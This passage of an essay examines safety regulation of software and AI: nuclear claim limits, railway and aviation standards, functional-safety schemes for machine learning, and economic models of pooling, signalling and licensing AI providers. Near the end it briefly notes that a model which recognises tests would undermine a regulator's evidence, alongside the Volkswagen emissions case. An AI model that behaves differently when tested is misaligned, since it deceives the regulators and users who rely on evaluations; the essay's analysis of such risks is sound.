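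A poor result from the outside team also weakens the evidence of production excellence. If the team finds many faults, correcting them is not enough, because the process that let them through has probably let others through. The operator must re-examine the whole production process for similar errors and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. If the operator already knows of a weakness in the vendor's process, it must compensate with extra work aimed at that weakness, and ONR does not let the operator also count that work as an independent check.

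ONR highly recommends statistical testing. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free tests, while a best estimate takes only about 7,000. But ONR wants the case for the software to rest mainly on the quality of the design, the process and the analysis, with test statistics in support. No formula converts good engineering practice into a failure rate, so the inspector has to judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the claimed rate.

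### One demand a century

Suppose a certain fault in a reactor occurs once a century, and a computer must then shut the reactor down. If it fails, there is an accident. The operator's target is no more than one such accident in 10 million years. The allowed probability of failure per demand is

(1 accident / 10,000,000 years) ÷ (1 demand / 100 years) = 1 / 100,000

The operator can claim a failure probability no lower than 1 in 10,000 for the computer, which gives one accident in a million years. The operator has to get the remaining tenfold reduction in risk elsewhere.

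A second, independent system that fails no more than once in ten demands would be enough:

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

This assumes that the two systems fail independently. Suppose instead that half the faults that disable the computer also disable the backup. Both then fail together about once in 20,000 demands, and the accident rate is one in 2 million years, five times the target. ONR says that whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent "remains an open question despite significant research". When an operator needs more reliability than it can claim for a single computer, ONR therefore expects the backup to be simple hardware. It may accept two different computers as a special case, after a detailed analysis that includes an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail.

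The protection systems at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, together had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. The justification credited the primary system with 1 failure in 1,000 demands and the secondary with 1 in 10,000, and relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

An operator might instead seek the factor of ten by reducing how often the shutdown computer has to act. For example, an ordinary control system could correct the fault first. ONR allows some credit for this but is wary of operators who combine many small claims. If three control systems each failed 3 times in 10 and were independent, all three would fail together only 27 times in 1,000. That would cut demands on the shutdown computer by a factor of nearly forty, though each claim alone is too small to trigger a full assessment. ONR therefore limits the combined credit for such systems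 to about a factor of ten. If the operator wants more, the inspector should consider assessing them as safety systems.

### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

Nothing about software changes abruptly at 1 failure in 10,000 demands, so it is fair to ask why the limit isn't 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 30,000. The starting figure of three in ten looks even stranger. ONR explains that operators often claim about 1 in 10, and it set the threshold a little above that so that those claims would clearly need a full justification. The threshold is the point where scrutiny begins, not an estimate of how often computers fail.

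Testing time explains part of the 1 in 10,000 limit but doesn't justify it on its own. If each test takes five minutes, 46,000 tests take about 160 days on one test rig, and testing a claim ten times stronger would take more than four years. But an operator with ten rigs could finish the longer programme in 160 days.

A stronger defence is that more tests cannot remove doubt about the tests themselves. ONR, too, wants tests that represent real use and warns that an oracle can be hard to build. Suppose an inspector thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the tests misrepresent real demands so badly that the system would fail 1 real demand in 10. That doubt alone contributes

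1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

to the expected failure rate, and a million further tests of the same kind would not reduce it. An inspector with different doubts would get a different number, so the exact position of the limit is a matter of judgement. But some limit follows from any doubt that testing cannot remove, and a published one at least gives every operator the same answer and lets them plan a backup before they build.

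ONR ties the limit to "current techniques" and accepts that advances in software engineering could one day support an adequate case for a lower failure rate, which it would then assess. It similarly said in 2008 that it would not rule out a strong case, but the limit was still 1 in 10,000 in 2023. Perhaps nobody has brought a good enough case, or perhaps operators find it cheaper to add a simple hardware backup than to argue for a lower rate.

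## Ruling out techniques and prescribing process

ONR's claim limit and the 100 per cent assumption for medical software are both numerical. Other rule-setters do not use failure rates. Some discourage techniques whose results nobody knows how to check, others tell vendors how to work and then audit whether they did, and European railway rules do both.

### Machine learning in railway software

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), better known as EN 50716, covers the software in signalling systems and on trains. Its five integrity levels run from Basic Integrity, for functions whose effect on safety falls below SIL 1, up to SIL 4. For each level, the standard grades programming techniques on a scale from "mandatory" to "not recommended". AI and machine learning share one entry among the techniques for software architecture. The standard makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic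 Integrity, and grades them "not recommended" at SIL 1 to SIL 4.

A "not recommended" entry is a conservative default that a vendor can rebut. Under the standard's definition, a vendor may use such a technique if it records its reasons in its quality assurance plan. If the vendor uses one of the standard's approved combinations of techniques, the assessor must accept the choice and check only that the vendor applied the techniques correctly. If the vendor justifies a different set, the assessor "may find this acceptable", which implies that the assessor may also refuse it.

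It is hard to see how a vendor would succeed at the higher levels. SIL 3 and SIL 4 make traceability mandatory, so the vendor must be able to link each requirement to the parts of the design and code that fulfil it. According to CENELEC's own guidance, machine learning does not break requirements down in this way. A written rationale deals with the "not recommended" entry but doesn't supply the missing links. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, traceability is only "highly recommended", so the vendor may propose an alternative.

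The guidance also gives four reasons for caution, which it calls hard problems because nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or those under development. A vendor might, for example, train a neural network to spot people on a level crossing from a camera image.

- **Training data.** The examples must cover enough cases that the camera is unlikely to meet one they left out, such as a person lying down in snow.
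- **Verification.** Nobody can read the structure of the trained network, so testers don't know how much of it their tests have exercised. They can't fill the gaps by analysing the code either.
- **Validation.** The network is useful because it handles cases that nobody specified in advance, which also makes it hard to check that it has learned the right function. It may have learned to recognise high-visibility jackets.
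- **Adversarial inputs.** A small change to an image can completely change what the network sees in it. CENELEC puts this down partly to the network's reliance on statistical correlations instead of causes.

These are good reasons to doubt a very strong claim about the camera, but weaker reasons to doubt a modest one. Railway standards associate SIL 1 with a rate of less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Running for 300,000 hours without a failure would support that claim at 95 per cent confidence, and a hundred cameras would collect those hours in about four months. The tester would not need to understand the network, but somebody would have to notice every miss, and the trial sites would have to represent the crossings where the system will work. For SIL 4, which allows less than one failure in 100 million hours, the same hundred cameras would need more than 300 years. A single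 entry for all four levels ignores the fact that a vendor could realistically test a SIL 1 claim but not a SIL 4 claim.

### The 2026 draft amendment

CENELEC circulated a draft amendment in April 2026 that leaves the entry unchanged. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* explains that the restriction is difficult to relax because there are no mature and widely accepted standards for verifying and validating AI in fields like railways. The draft keeps the four problems almost word for word, but drops a 2023 sentence stating that only industries without rigorous software verification were building machine learning into their products and processes.

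The draft mainly clarifies that the entry applies to functions that run on the railway, and not directly to the tools that engineers use to write or test software. The "not recommended" entry would not apply if a vendor asked a language model to draft the code for a signalling system, but the code would still have to pass the standard's usual checks. For tools that run in the cloud and keep changing, the draft advises vendors to record the model version and perhaps keep a local copy, so that they can reproduce the result years later. CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to respond, and iTeh Standards lists a publication date in April 2027.

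Waiting for accepted methods is somewhat circular, because railway vendors have little reason to pay for developing them while the standard discourages the products that would need them. But the railway committee could borrow methods from other industries. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) surveys standards work on AI, including documents on road vehicles and aircraft that the committee could draw on.

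### The narrower entry in IEC 61508

The software part of IEC 61508 (part 3, 2010 edition) also has an entry called "artificial intelligence – fault correction". It covers systems that use AI while running to predict faults, correct them or limit their effects. People sometimes cite the entry as a general prohibition on AI, but it does not mention networks that perform the safety function themselves, like the one monitoring the level crossing.

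| Level | EN 50716: AI and machine learning in the software architecture | IEC 61508-3 (2010): AI for fault correction |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Integrity | No recommendation | No such level |
| SIL 1 | Not recommended | No recommendation |
| SIL 2 to SIL 4 | Not recommended | Not recommended |

IEC 61508 also lets a vendor depart from the entry, but the vendor should agree its reasons with the assessor during safety planning. If a vendor's network performs the safety function, the entry's narrow wording may not cover it, but the rest of part 3 still applies, and that was written with conventional programs in mind. The IEC's experts have been drafting a third edition for several years. The ISO and IEC report on AI and functional safety, published in 2024, still took its definitions from the 2010 edition. The team that maintains part 3 has a task force on AI, which worked with the group that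 wrote that report, so the drafters of the new edition have at least encountered the subject.

### Grading AI by use and by how well it can be checked

That report is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It offers an example of a scheme that assesses each component on two factors, rather than judging the technology as a whole. One factor is what the AI does, for which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unaltered Indian edition of the report, gives six usage levels.

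| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that makes no automated decisions |
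| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept apart so that it has no effect on it |

A component also has a class, which depends on how far engineers can show that it has the properties safety requires. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no such methods are known. At usage levels A1 to C, a Class I component follows the existing standards, a Class II component must meet additional requirements, and a Class III component has no accepted route. At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

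The risk at Level C is easy to underestimate because the AI has no safety function but can still affect how often the safeguard is needed. Suppose an AI system steers a warehouse truck, and a conventional laser scanner stops the truck when someone is in its way. If the AI drives at a worker once a year and the scanner fails once in 10,000 demands, the truck will hit someone about once in 10,000 years. If a software update makes the AI drive at someone every month, the truck will hit someone about once in 830 years, a twelvefold increase in risk with the same scanner.

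The scheme draws finer distinctions than the railway entry. An assessor could accept a neural network in a safety function if the vendor can supply Class II evidence, and the scheme doesn't restrict harmless uses. But it doesn't settle the hard cases. A single product usually contains components of different classes, and according to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or Class III, depending on whether suitable methods exist. An assessor who places a network in Class III has in effect decided that its safety claim is untestable, and the outcome for the vendor is the same as under the railway standard.

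A vendor can also design around the problem, and Egawa and Mariani describe three patterns. The system can switch to a simple back-up without AI when it detects unsafe conditions, or a supervisor can confine the AI to actions known to be safe. If neither is possible, several AI components can vote. The first two patterns make safety depend on something an assessor may be able to check, much as the turntable interlock did on the Therac-25. Egawa and Mariani recommend using different teams, training data and hardware to make shared errors less likely, but voting is still harder to credit because networks trained on similar images may well fail together, as Knight and Leveson's program versions did.

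ISO and the IEC are now turning the report into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, says that part 1 contains requirements and that vendors are meant to use it together with existing safety standards. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, describes part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project listing, *Artificial intelligence*. BSI reports that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Since part 1 supplements other standards, its publication would not by itself remove the railway entry. However, it could supply accepted methods, whose absence is CENELEC's stated reason for keeping the entry.

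Kindermann (2025), who runs functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and is involved in the work on TS 22440, describes the vendor's choice in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He writes that if he had to defend using AI for safety today, people would ask why he had taken the risk, but one day he might have to explain why he had not used AI that would have prevented an accident. A default against a technique does harm if the technique would have saved lives, and that harm is hard to see because nobody investigates the accidents that a missing product would have prevented. Kindermann also thinks that people who cheer when a trained system behaves nicely should be asked about managing requirements, controlling versions and proving that the concept is valid. He reports that the TS 22440 group is moving towards such rules about how vendors work.

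### Objectives instead of failure rates in aviation

Aviation has relied on such rules for decades. DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, is the usual basis for approving software on airliners, though regulators may accept other methods. The aircraft's safety analysts first decide how bad the consequences could be if the software went wrong. That severity determines the software level, which sets how many objectives the vendor must meet. An auditor can check each objective, for example that the source code is traceable to the detailed requirements. For some objectives, someone who did not do the work must check it.

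| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which need independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | 2 |
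| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The largest step is from D to C, where the vendor has to meet 36 more objectives. Moving from B to A adds only two, but the vendor must have 12 more objectives checked independently. Testing also gets stricter. At level C the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

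Suppose the engines' thrust reversers should deploy if the pilot has selected them and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. The programmer mistakenly writes "and" instead of "or", so the program requires both sets of wheels to be down. A test with the reversers selected and all the wheels down runs the faulty line and passes. A second test, in the air with nothing selected, produces the opposite decision and also passes. Those two tests satisfy level B for this decision. Level A also requires a test with the reversers selected and only one set of wheels down, which exposes the mistake because the reversers fail to deploy. Four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough for level A.

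DO-178C does not give a failure rate for any level, and it warns analysts not to infer one. Analysts calculate how often hardware will break and compare the result with the limit for the aircraft, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Meeting DO-178C's objectives takes a lot of work, but it earns the aircraft maker generous credit, because analysts then rely on the objectives to deal with software faults and leave those faults out of the calculation. This is almost the reverse of the rule for medical software.

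### Whether process is evidence of safety

The objection to this approach is that a vendor can do everything the standard requires and still produce a dangerous system. No one has established what failure rate results from meeting 71 objectives. The railway standard requires the same techniques for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the permitted failure rates differ by a factor of ten. The prescribed software techniques therefore cannot explain why a SIL 4 system would be ten times as reliable as a SIL 3 system, if it is.

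A process can also start from a wrong premise. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had classed an unintended activation of this software in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The software met its requirements, and more thorough testing against them would have confirmed this.

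The argument for prescribing process is that an assessor has nothing else to inspect. CENELEC acknowledges that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults. Its standard therefore has assessors verify compliance by inspecting documents, of which it lists 47 kinds, and, where appropriate, by auditing or watching tests. They also judge whether the vendor's staff are competent. An assessor can do all this before anyone relies on the product, at a cost the vendor can bear. In the case of the Therac-25, someone auditing AECL's process could have noticed the gaps in its specifications and test planning before the company sold the first machine.

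"Nothing else" is an exaggeration, because someone can also examine the finished program, as ONR expects, and that can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 demands. The reply is much stronger for one failure in a billion hours, because no feasible test can demonstrate a rate that low. Even there, a good process record is useful mainly for ruling out carelessness. It does not show that the software meets the target, and an aircraft maker that leaves software out of its calculation is treating the record as proof that it does.

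Process evidence is weaker still for machine learning. CENELEC expects vendors to write the training program and the software that runs the finished network in the conventional way. An auditor can check both, along with how the vendor collected and labelled its data. But training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine what the network does, so the auditor has no line of code to trace back to a requirement. The railway standard prescribes process for ordinary software because CENELEC knows which steps to require. It has not yet agreed on the steps for trained software, so the standard advises against using it.

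## Why vendors who differ in safety end up under the same requirement

The railway entry on machine learning and ONR's claim limit both apply equally to careful and careless vendors, because assessors have no accepted way to tell them apart. Economists have studied markets with this kind of problem since 1970, and their models help explain when a uniform requirement makes sense, what its drawbacks are, and how it changes vendors' incentives to make safer products.

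### Used cars and education

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) considers used cars, whose owners know their faults while buyers do not. In its example, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car would sell if buyers could see its quality. Since they can't, all cars must have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. No cars sell at any other price either, because the cars on offer are worth, on average, at most three quarters of that price to a buyer.

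Owners of good cars would like to prove that their cars are good. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when people in that position can do so, using the example of job applicants. An employer would pay 2 for a productive worker and 1 for an unproductive one, but can't tell them apart. In the example, education doesn't make anyone more productive, but a unit of it costs an unproductive worker 1 and a productive worker only 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker who gets 1.5 units has 1.25 left after the cost, which is better than a wage of 1. An unproductive worker would have only 0.5 left, so they don't get the education, and the employer can tell the two apart.

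This is a separating equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour, and what people believe about each other fits what they see. In a separating equilibrium, people who differ in the hidden quality reveal it by behaving differently. If they all behave the same way, an observer learns nothing about that quality, and the equilibrium is called pooling.

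Spence also found pooling equilibria, some of which waste money. Suppose half the applicants are productive. The employer pays 1.5, the average, to anyone with 0.4 units of education, and assumes that anyone with less is unproductive. Both kinds of worker get exactly 0.4 units, because going without would reduce their wages by more than the education costs. The employer learns nothing from the requirement but never sees any reason to drop it. Spence concludes that job prerequisites can be stable but "convey no information".

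Competition can break up some pools. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof, Spence and Joseph Stiglitz shared, describes Stiglitz's work with Michael Rothschild on insurance. If every customer bought the same policy at the same premium, a rival could offer a cheaper policy with a large deductible. Low-risk customers would switch, high-risk customers would stay, and the first insurer would lose money. A safety regulator has no rival in its own territory, so nobody draws safer vendors away from its pooled requirement by offering them a lighter one.

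### The same belief, the same requirement and the same conduct

An assessor may believe the same thing about two vendors and still set them different requirements. For example, a regulator equally unsure about two makers of infusion pumps may demand more from the one whose pumps deliver morphine than from the one whose pumps deliver saline.

A regulator may also impose the same requirement on vendors that it believes differ in safety. A town council that sets a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour outside a school knows that some drivers could safely go faster. It sets one limit because a single number is easy to remember and enforce, and because drivers would resent a police officer who exempted the ones he trusted. Similarly, one safety rule costs a regulator less to write and inspect for than many, and vendors will demand an explanation if a competitor gets an exemption.

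Vendors under the same requirement may still behave differently. One pump maker may fit only the required valve, while another also adds an alarm. Vendors may also behave the same way when no rule requires it, for example because hospitals expect a certain certificate. Economists use the term "pooling equilibrium" for this sameness in vendors' behavior. "Pooling of requirements" refers only to imposing the same requirement on all vendors, which an assessor may do after seeing no difference in their behavior and so having no reason to believe different things about them.

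One way to tell pooling from a rule that is uniform for simplicity or fairness is to ask whether the rule would survive if the rule-setter knew every vendor's true failure rate. The school speed limit probably would, but ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000 probably would not, since ONR ties it to what current techniques can show. The medical software classes are a mixed case, because makers may have to choose a class before the program exists and has a failure rate. The distinction matters because better tests can end pooling but are no reason to abandon a rule that is uniform for fairness.

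### A barrier that pays only for weak vendors

Suppose an accident costs 1,000, in whatever unit the regulator uses, and each vendor's safeguard faces one demand a year. Safe vendors' safeguards fail once in 1,000 demands, and weak vendors' fail once in 10. An external barrier costs 20 a year and removes 90 per cent of the expected loss.

| Per vendor, per year | Safe vendor | Weak vendor |
|---|---|---|
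| Expected loss without the barrier | 1 | 100 |
| Expected loss with the barrier | 0.1 | 10 |
| Loss the barrier prevents | 0.9 | 90 |
| Net benefit after paying 20 for the barrier | −19.1 | +70 |

A regulator that could recognise the weak vendors would require the barrier only from them. One that can't must require it from everybody or nobody. If a share s of the vendors are safe, the barrier is worth imposing on all of them when

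0.9s + 90(1 − s) > 20

s < 70 / 89.1 ≈ 0.79

The regulator should require the barrier unless more than about 79 per cent of vendors are safe. Even if three in four vendors do not need it, requiring it from all of them is better than requiring it from none. The average loss depends mostly on the weak vendors, because each causes a hundred times the expected loss of a safe one.

Many regulators would count an accident as worse than its cost in money, perhaps because the victims never agreed to the risk. If the regulator weights accidents threefold, the barrier prevents a weighted loss of 2.7 for a safe vendor and 270 for a weak one, and the condition becomes

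2.7s + 270(1 − s) > 20

s < 250 / 267.3 ≈ 0.94

The regulator now imposes the barrier unless more than about 94 per cent of vendors are safe. A regulator that assumed every safeguard would fail, as makers of medical software do when they choose a class, would put the expected loss at 1,000 for each vendor and require the barrier even if it knew that every vendor was safe. That rule is more cautious than pooling alone, which assigns each vendor the group's average expected loss.

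Pooling can also make a regulator too lenient. With unweighted accidents and 90 safe vendors out of 100, the regulator requires no barriers, and the ten weak vendors go without barriers that would have brought a net benefit of 70 each, or 700 a year in total. With 60 safe vendors out of 100, it requires barriers from everyone, and the 60 safe vendors waste 19.1 each, or 1,146 a year in total. These totals are the most that society should pay per year in each case to find out which vendors are weak.

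If the demands in this example can be simulated, 30 trials would nearly settle which vendor is safe, since a weak safeguard gets through 30 without a failure only about 4 per cent of the time and a safe one about 97 per cent. But if an accident cost 10 million, and the safe vendor's safeguard failed once in 10 million demands and the weak vendor's once in 100,000, the expected losses would still be 1 and 100, and every other figure above would stay the same. Ruling out the weak vendor's failure rate at 95 per cent confidence would then take about 300,000 failure-free demands. The case for pooling is therefore strongest when accidents are rare and very severe.

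The example ignores vendors who leave the market because they can't afford the requirement. Marette (2007), in *The Minimum Safety Standard, Consumers' Information, and Competition*, models two firms that can each pay to raise the chance that their products are safe, at a cost that rises with the square of that chance. Buyers can't see which products are safe. In most cases the best minimum standard leaves only one firm, because only a monopolist earns enough to pay for the required effort. When safety is very expensive, no standard prevents the kind of market collapse Akerlof described. Marette assumes that the regulator can observe each firm's effort perfectly and at no cost. A regulator who observed effort less accurately would presumably do no better.

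### What an improvement earns

Suppose the barrier is compulsory and a weak vendor could make its safeguard as good as a safe vendor's for 15 a year, by means the regulator can't see. The vendor would still have to install the barrier, so the improvement would reduce the expected loss from 10 to 0.1. That reduction is worth 9.9 to society, less than the improvement costs. If the regulator could see the improvement and lift the requirement, society would face an expected loss of 1 instead of a total cost of 30 from the barrier and the remaining accidents, so the improvement would be worth 29. A vendor that doesn't pay for its accidents would save the 20 it spends on the barrier if the regulator saw the improvement, and would gain nothing otherwise.

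Akerlof noticed that when buyers judge sellers by their group's average, the returns to good quality go mainly to the group rather than to the seller who provided it. Suppose 78 of an industry's 100 vendors are safe, one short of the threshold for lifting the requirement. If one more becomes safe, and the regulator somehow learns the new total, it lifts the requirement and the industry saves 2,000 a year. The vendor that improved saves only 20 of this. The 21 vendors that are still weak also save 20 each, and they now run without a barrier they need.

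Safe vendors would pay up to 20 a year for a test that proved their safety. (A vendor that bears its own accident costs would pay up to 19.1, because it would lose the small protection that the barrier gave it.) The best thing about a conservative default is that it creates this demand for proof. But a weak vendor would also pay up to 20 to pass, so the test is useful only if weak vendors can't pass it or would have to pay more than 20 to do so.

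Suppose the test costs a safe vendor 8. If passing would cost a weak vendor 30, only safe vendors take the test, and the regulator can excuse them. If passing would cost a weak vendor 12, every vendor takes it. In an industry of 100 vendors, 90 of them safe, this could last indefinitely, with the regulator excusing every vendor that passes and threatening any other with the barrier. All 100 would pay for a test that doesn't help the regulator distinguish safe vendors from weak ones, though the regulator would have excused them all without it. Process requirements run this risk if the paperwork costs careless firms about as much as careful ones.

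Cheating makes a safety test easier to pass for the vendors who should fail it. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions while it lasted. *Asymmetric information in the regulation of the access to markets* (Ghislandi and Kuhn, 2016) mentions this case alongside a model of drug approval in which the regulator understands the evidence no better than patients do. In the model, a drug company chooses how much effort to put into research, which others cannot observe. It then faces a trial that it can manipulate at a cost, and it is fined if the manipulation is discovered later. In the paper's simulations, companies put in more effort under regulation than in a free market if the trial is good enough at catching poor drugs. The difference shrinks as experience after launch becomes more likely to reveal a drug's quality. The case for a strict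 test before launch is therefore weaker for products whose faults soon become apparent in use.

A regulator can sometimes sort vendors without a test by offering them a choice, as insurers do with deductibles. In the barrier example, each vendor could either install the barrier or pay the full 1,000 for every accident. A safe vendor expects to pay 1 a year for accidents and a weak one 100, so the safe vendor accepts liability and the weak one installs the barrier. But if the weak vendor can pay no more than 150 before going bankrupt, it expects to pay only 15 a year, which is less than the barrier costs, so it accepts liability too. Sorting also requires vendors to know how safe they are. A vendor as confident as AECL claimed to be about the Therac-25 would probably choose liability.

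The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues that official assurances of safety encourage pooling because consumers stop comparing products. After buyers found lead paint on toys from China, it writes, large importers asked for more regulation so that customers would again assume that all toys were safe. This is plausible for toys, where some American manufacturers were already competing on safety at a higher price. However, the absence of a government guarantee evidently isn't enough to make sellers prove the quality of their products, since the institute concedes that makers of food supplements, which need no official approval, have not developed rigorous private tests.

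### When silence counts against a vendor

If vendors can prove how safe they are, an assessor should usually suspect those that don't. Suppose four vendors have expected losses of 1, 10, 40 and 100, and everyone knows that each has free and reliable proof of its own figure. The regulator charges a vendor that publishes its proof a fee equal to its expected loss, and charges each silent vendor the average for all silent vendors. If all four stay silent, that average is about 38, so the two best vendors publish. The average for the other two is then 70, so the vendor with a loss of 40 publishes as well. Only the worst vendor gains nothing by publishing, so the regulator can infer from its silence that its expected loss is 100.

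Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this "unraveling" result in 1981. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) explains that it fails if a seller may have no evidence, as Dye found in 1985 and Jung and Kwon in 1988. A seller with a bad test result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no result.

In the example of 60 safe and 40 weak vendors, if only half of the safe vendors can prove their safety, those 30 do so and escape the barrier. The 70 silent vendors include 30 safe ones, so the chance that a silent vendor is safe falls from 60 to 43 per cent. Silence is some evidence against a vendor, but far from conclusive. If nobody can prove anything, all 100 are silent and the chance stays at 60 per cent. An assessor who treated silence about an untestable claim as an admission of weakness would be mistaken, though the average safety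 of the silent vendors might still justify the barrier.

An assessor can reasonably draw a stronger conclusion when a vendor withholds evidence it could provide, as when the maker of a short program won't show its code. But vendors can also avoid collecting evidence in the first place. Under the American chemicals law of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate an existing chemical only after finding that it posed an unreasonable risk. The agency lacked the data to make this finding, and the Cato Institute points out that producers had a reason not to collect any. Congress took 40 years to change the law. Unlike that law's permissive default, the compulsory barrier in the example gives safe vendors a reason to collect evidence.

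### Tests that sellers design

DeMarzo and colleagues study a seller who doesn't know the quality of its own product at first. This may describe many software vendors better than Akerlof's car owner, who knows the car's quality. The seller privately chooses a test, which may produce a verifiable result or none at all. It then decides whether to publish any result, and sells the product for what buyers think it is worth. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller publishes the result.

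Sellers will choose the test under which an uncertified product deserves the lowest price. Suppose buyers expect sellers to take a certain test, and set the price of an uncertified product accordingly. A seller could secretly take a different test, under which an uncertified product would deserve a lower price. If that test went badly, the seller could stay silent and still receive the higher price. Sellers can't gain this way only if they already use the test that gives uncertified products the lowest price.

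In practice this leads to simple pass/fail tests that are too easy. If product values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and tests produce no result half the time, whatever the product, then under DeMarzo and colleagues' rule sellers set the pass mark at about 41, which is also the price of an uncertified product. If tests produce no result only one time in ten, the pass mark drops to about 24. Sellers with a more dependable test set a lower pass mark because a missing certificate is then stronger evidence of failure, so even a weak pass is enough to earn a higher price than having no certificate.

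A regulator can make certificates more informative by setting a higher minimum pass mark. Where testing costs differ between sellers, a higher mark also means that fewer of them spend money on tests. The model supports letting someone other than the vendors decide what counts as passing a safety test. But it fits an ordinary market better than a regulator, because its prices move smoothly with buyers' beliefs, whereas a regulator that lifts a requirement at a stated level of safety has already fixed the pass mark. DeMarzo and colleagues also find that sellers with some private reason for confidence choose harder tests to set themselves apart, so a vendor's choice of test can be informative.

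### When a regulator can sort AI providers

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can keep every non-compliant AI provider out of a market and every compliant one in. The regulator in their model can't inspect a provider's system and sees only evidence about its outputs, which varies by chance. It charges an entry fee and offers licences that let a provider sell at a price that depends on the evidence, up to a cap. The licences work if every non-compliant provider expects to earn no more than the fee, and so stays away, while every compliant provider can find a licence on which it expects to earn more. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, for example, a pass/fail licence works only if a non-compliant provider would pass at most 6 per cent of the time, since 250 × 0.06 = 15.

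The paper proves that such licences exist if and only if the non-compliant kinds of evidence form a closed, convex set. Convexity, the main condition, means that a provider's random mixture of non-compliant systems must also count as non-compliant.

Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a chatbot must answer more than 80 per cent of questions correctly in both English and Spanish. One system scores 100 per cent in English and 70 in Spanish, and another scores the reverse, so neither complies. A provider that picks one of them at random for each question scores 85 per cent in both languages and complies without improving either system.

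The regulator cannot stop this without also deterring an honest provider whose single system scores 85 per cent in both. On any one question, that provider's evidence looks exactly like evidence from the mixture of the two non-compliant systems, so its expected earnings from a licence are the average of what those two systems would earn. If that average exceeds the fee, the expected earnings of at least one non-compliant system exceed it too.

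The cautious fallback is to treat every possible mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant. This excludes every non-compliant provider, but also some that comply. In the chatbot example, the requirement in effect rises from more than 80 per cent in each language to an average of more than 90 per cent across the two, which excludes the honest provider at 85 per cent. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists often have this problem, even if the regulator could enforce each item perfectly on its own, because a provider that fails any one item is non-compliant.

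The licences did work in a trial with image classifiers. Singh and colleagues trained two systems to distinguish land birds from water birds in photographs where 95 per cent of the water birds appeared against water. The non-compliant system often relied on the background, while the compliant one was trained in a way that reduced this. With the same fee of 15 and cap of 250, the compliant system's licence eventually reached the cap, and the non-compliant system couldn't earn back its fee.

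The proof assumes that providers know how their systems perform and enter only if they expect a profit. It also assumes that the regulator's evidence comes from the conditions the rule covers. A model that recognises tests would undermine this second assumption. The chatbot problem looks less serious if the regulator can ask thousands of independent questions, because it could then measure each language separately and apply the original rule to all but borderline cases. The cautious fallback is harder to avoid when evidence is scarce.

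### A safety floor that lowers safety

A regulator must also choose which firms the requirement applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. The developer chooses a level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. The firms share the revenue, which in the simplest version is proportional to the final level of safety.

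Suppose the developer and the specialist share revenue equally and every cost and revenue coefficient is 1. With no regulation, each firm adds 0.25 of safety, so the product reaches 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. If the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver at least 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist can still make a small profit by supplying the whole 0.49 itself. Final safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's drops to about 0.005.

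In the model, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by almost a quarter in the worst case. A lower floor changes nothing, and a floor above 0.5 can't reduce safety below its unregulated level. Laufer and colleagues prove that however the two firms divide the revenue, some floor on the specialist will reduce safety, as long as each firm gets a share.

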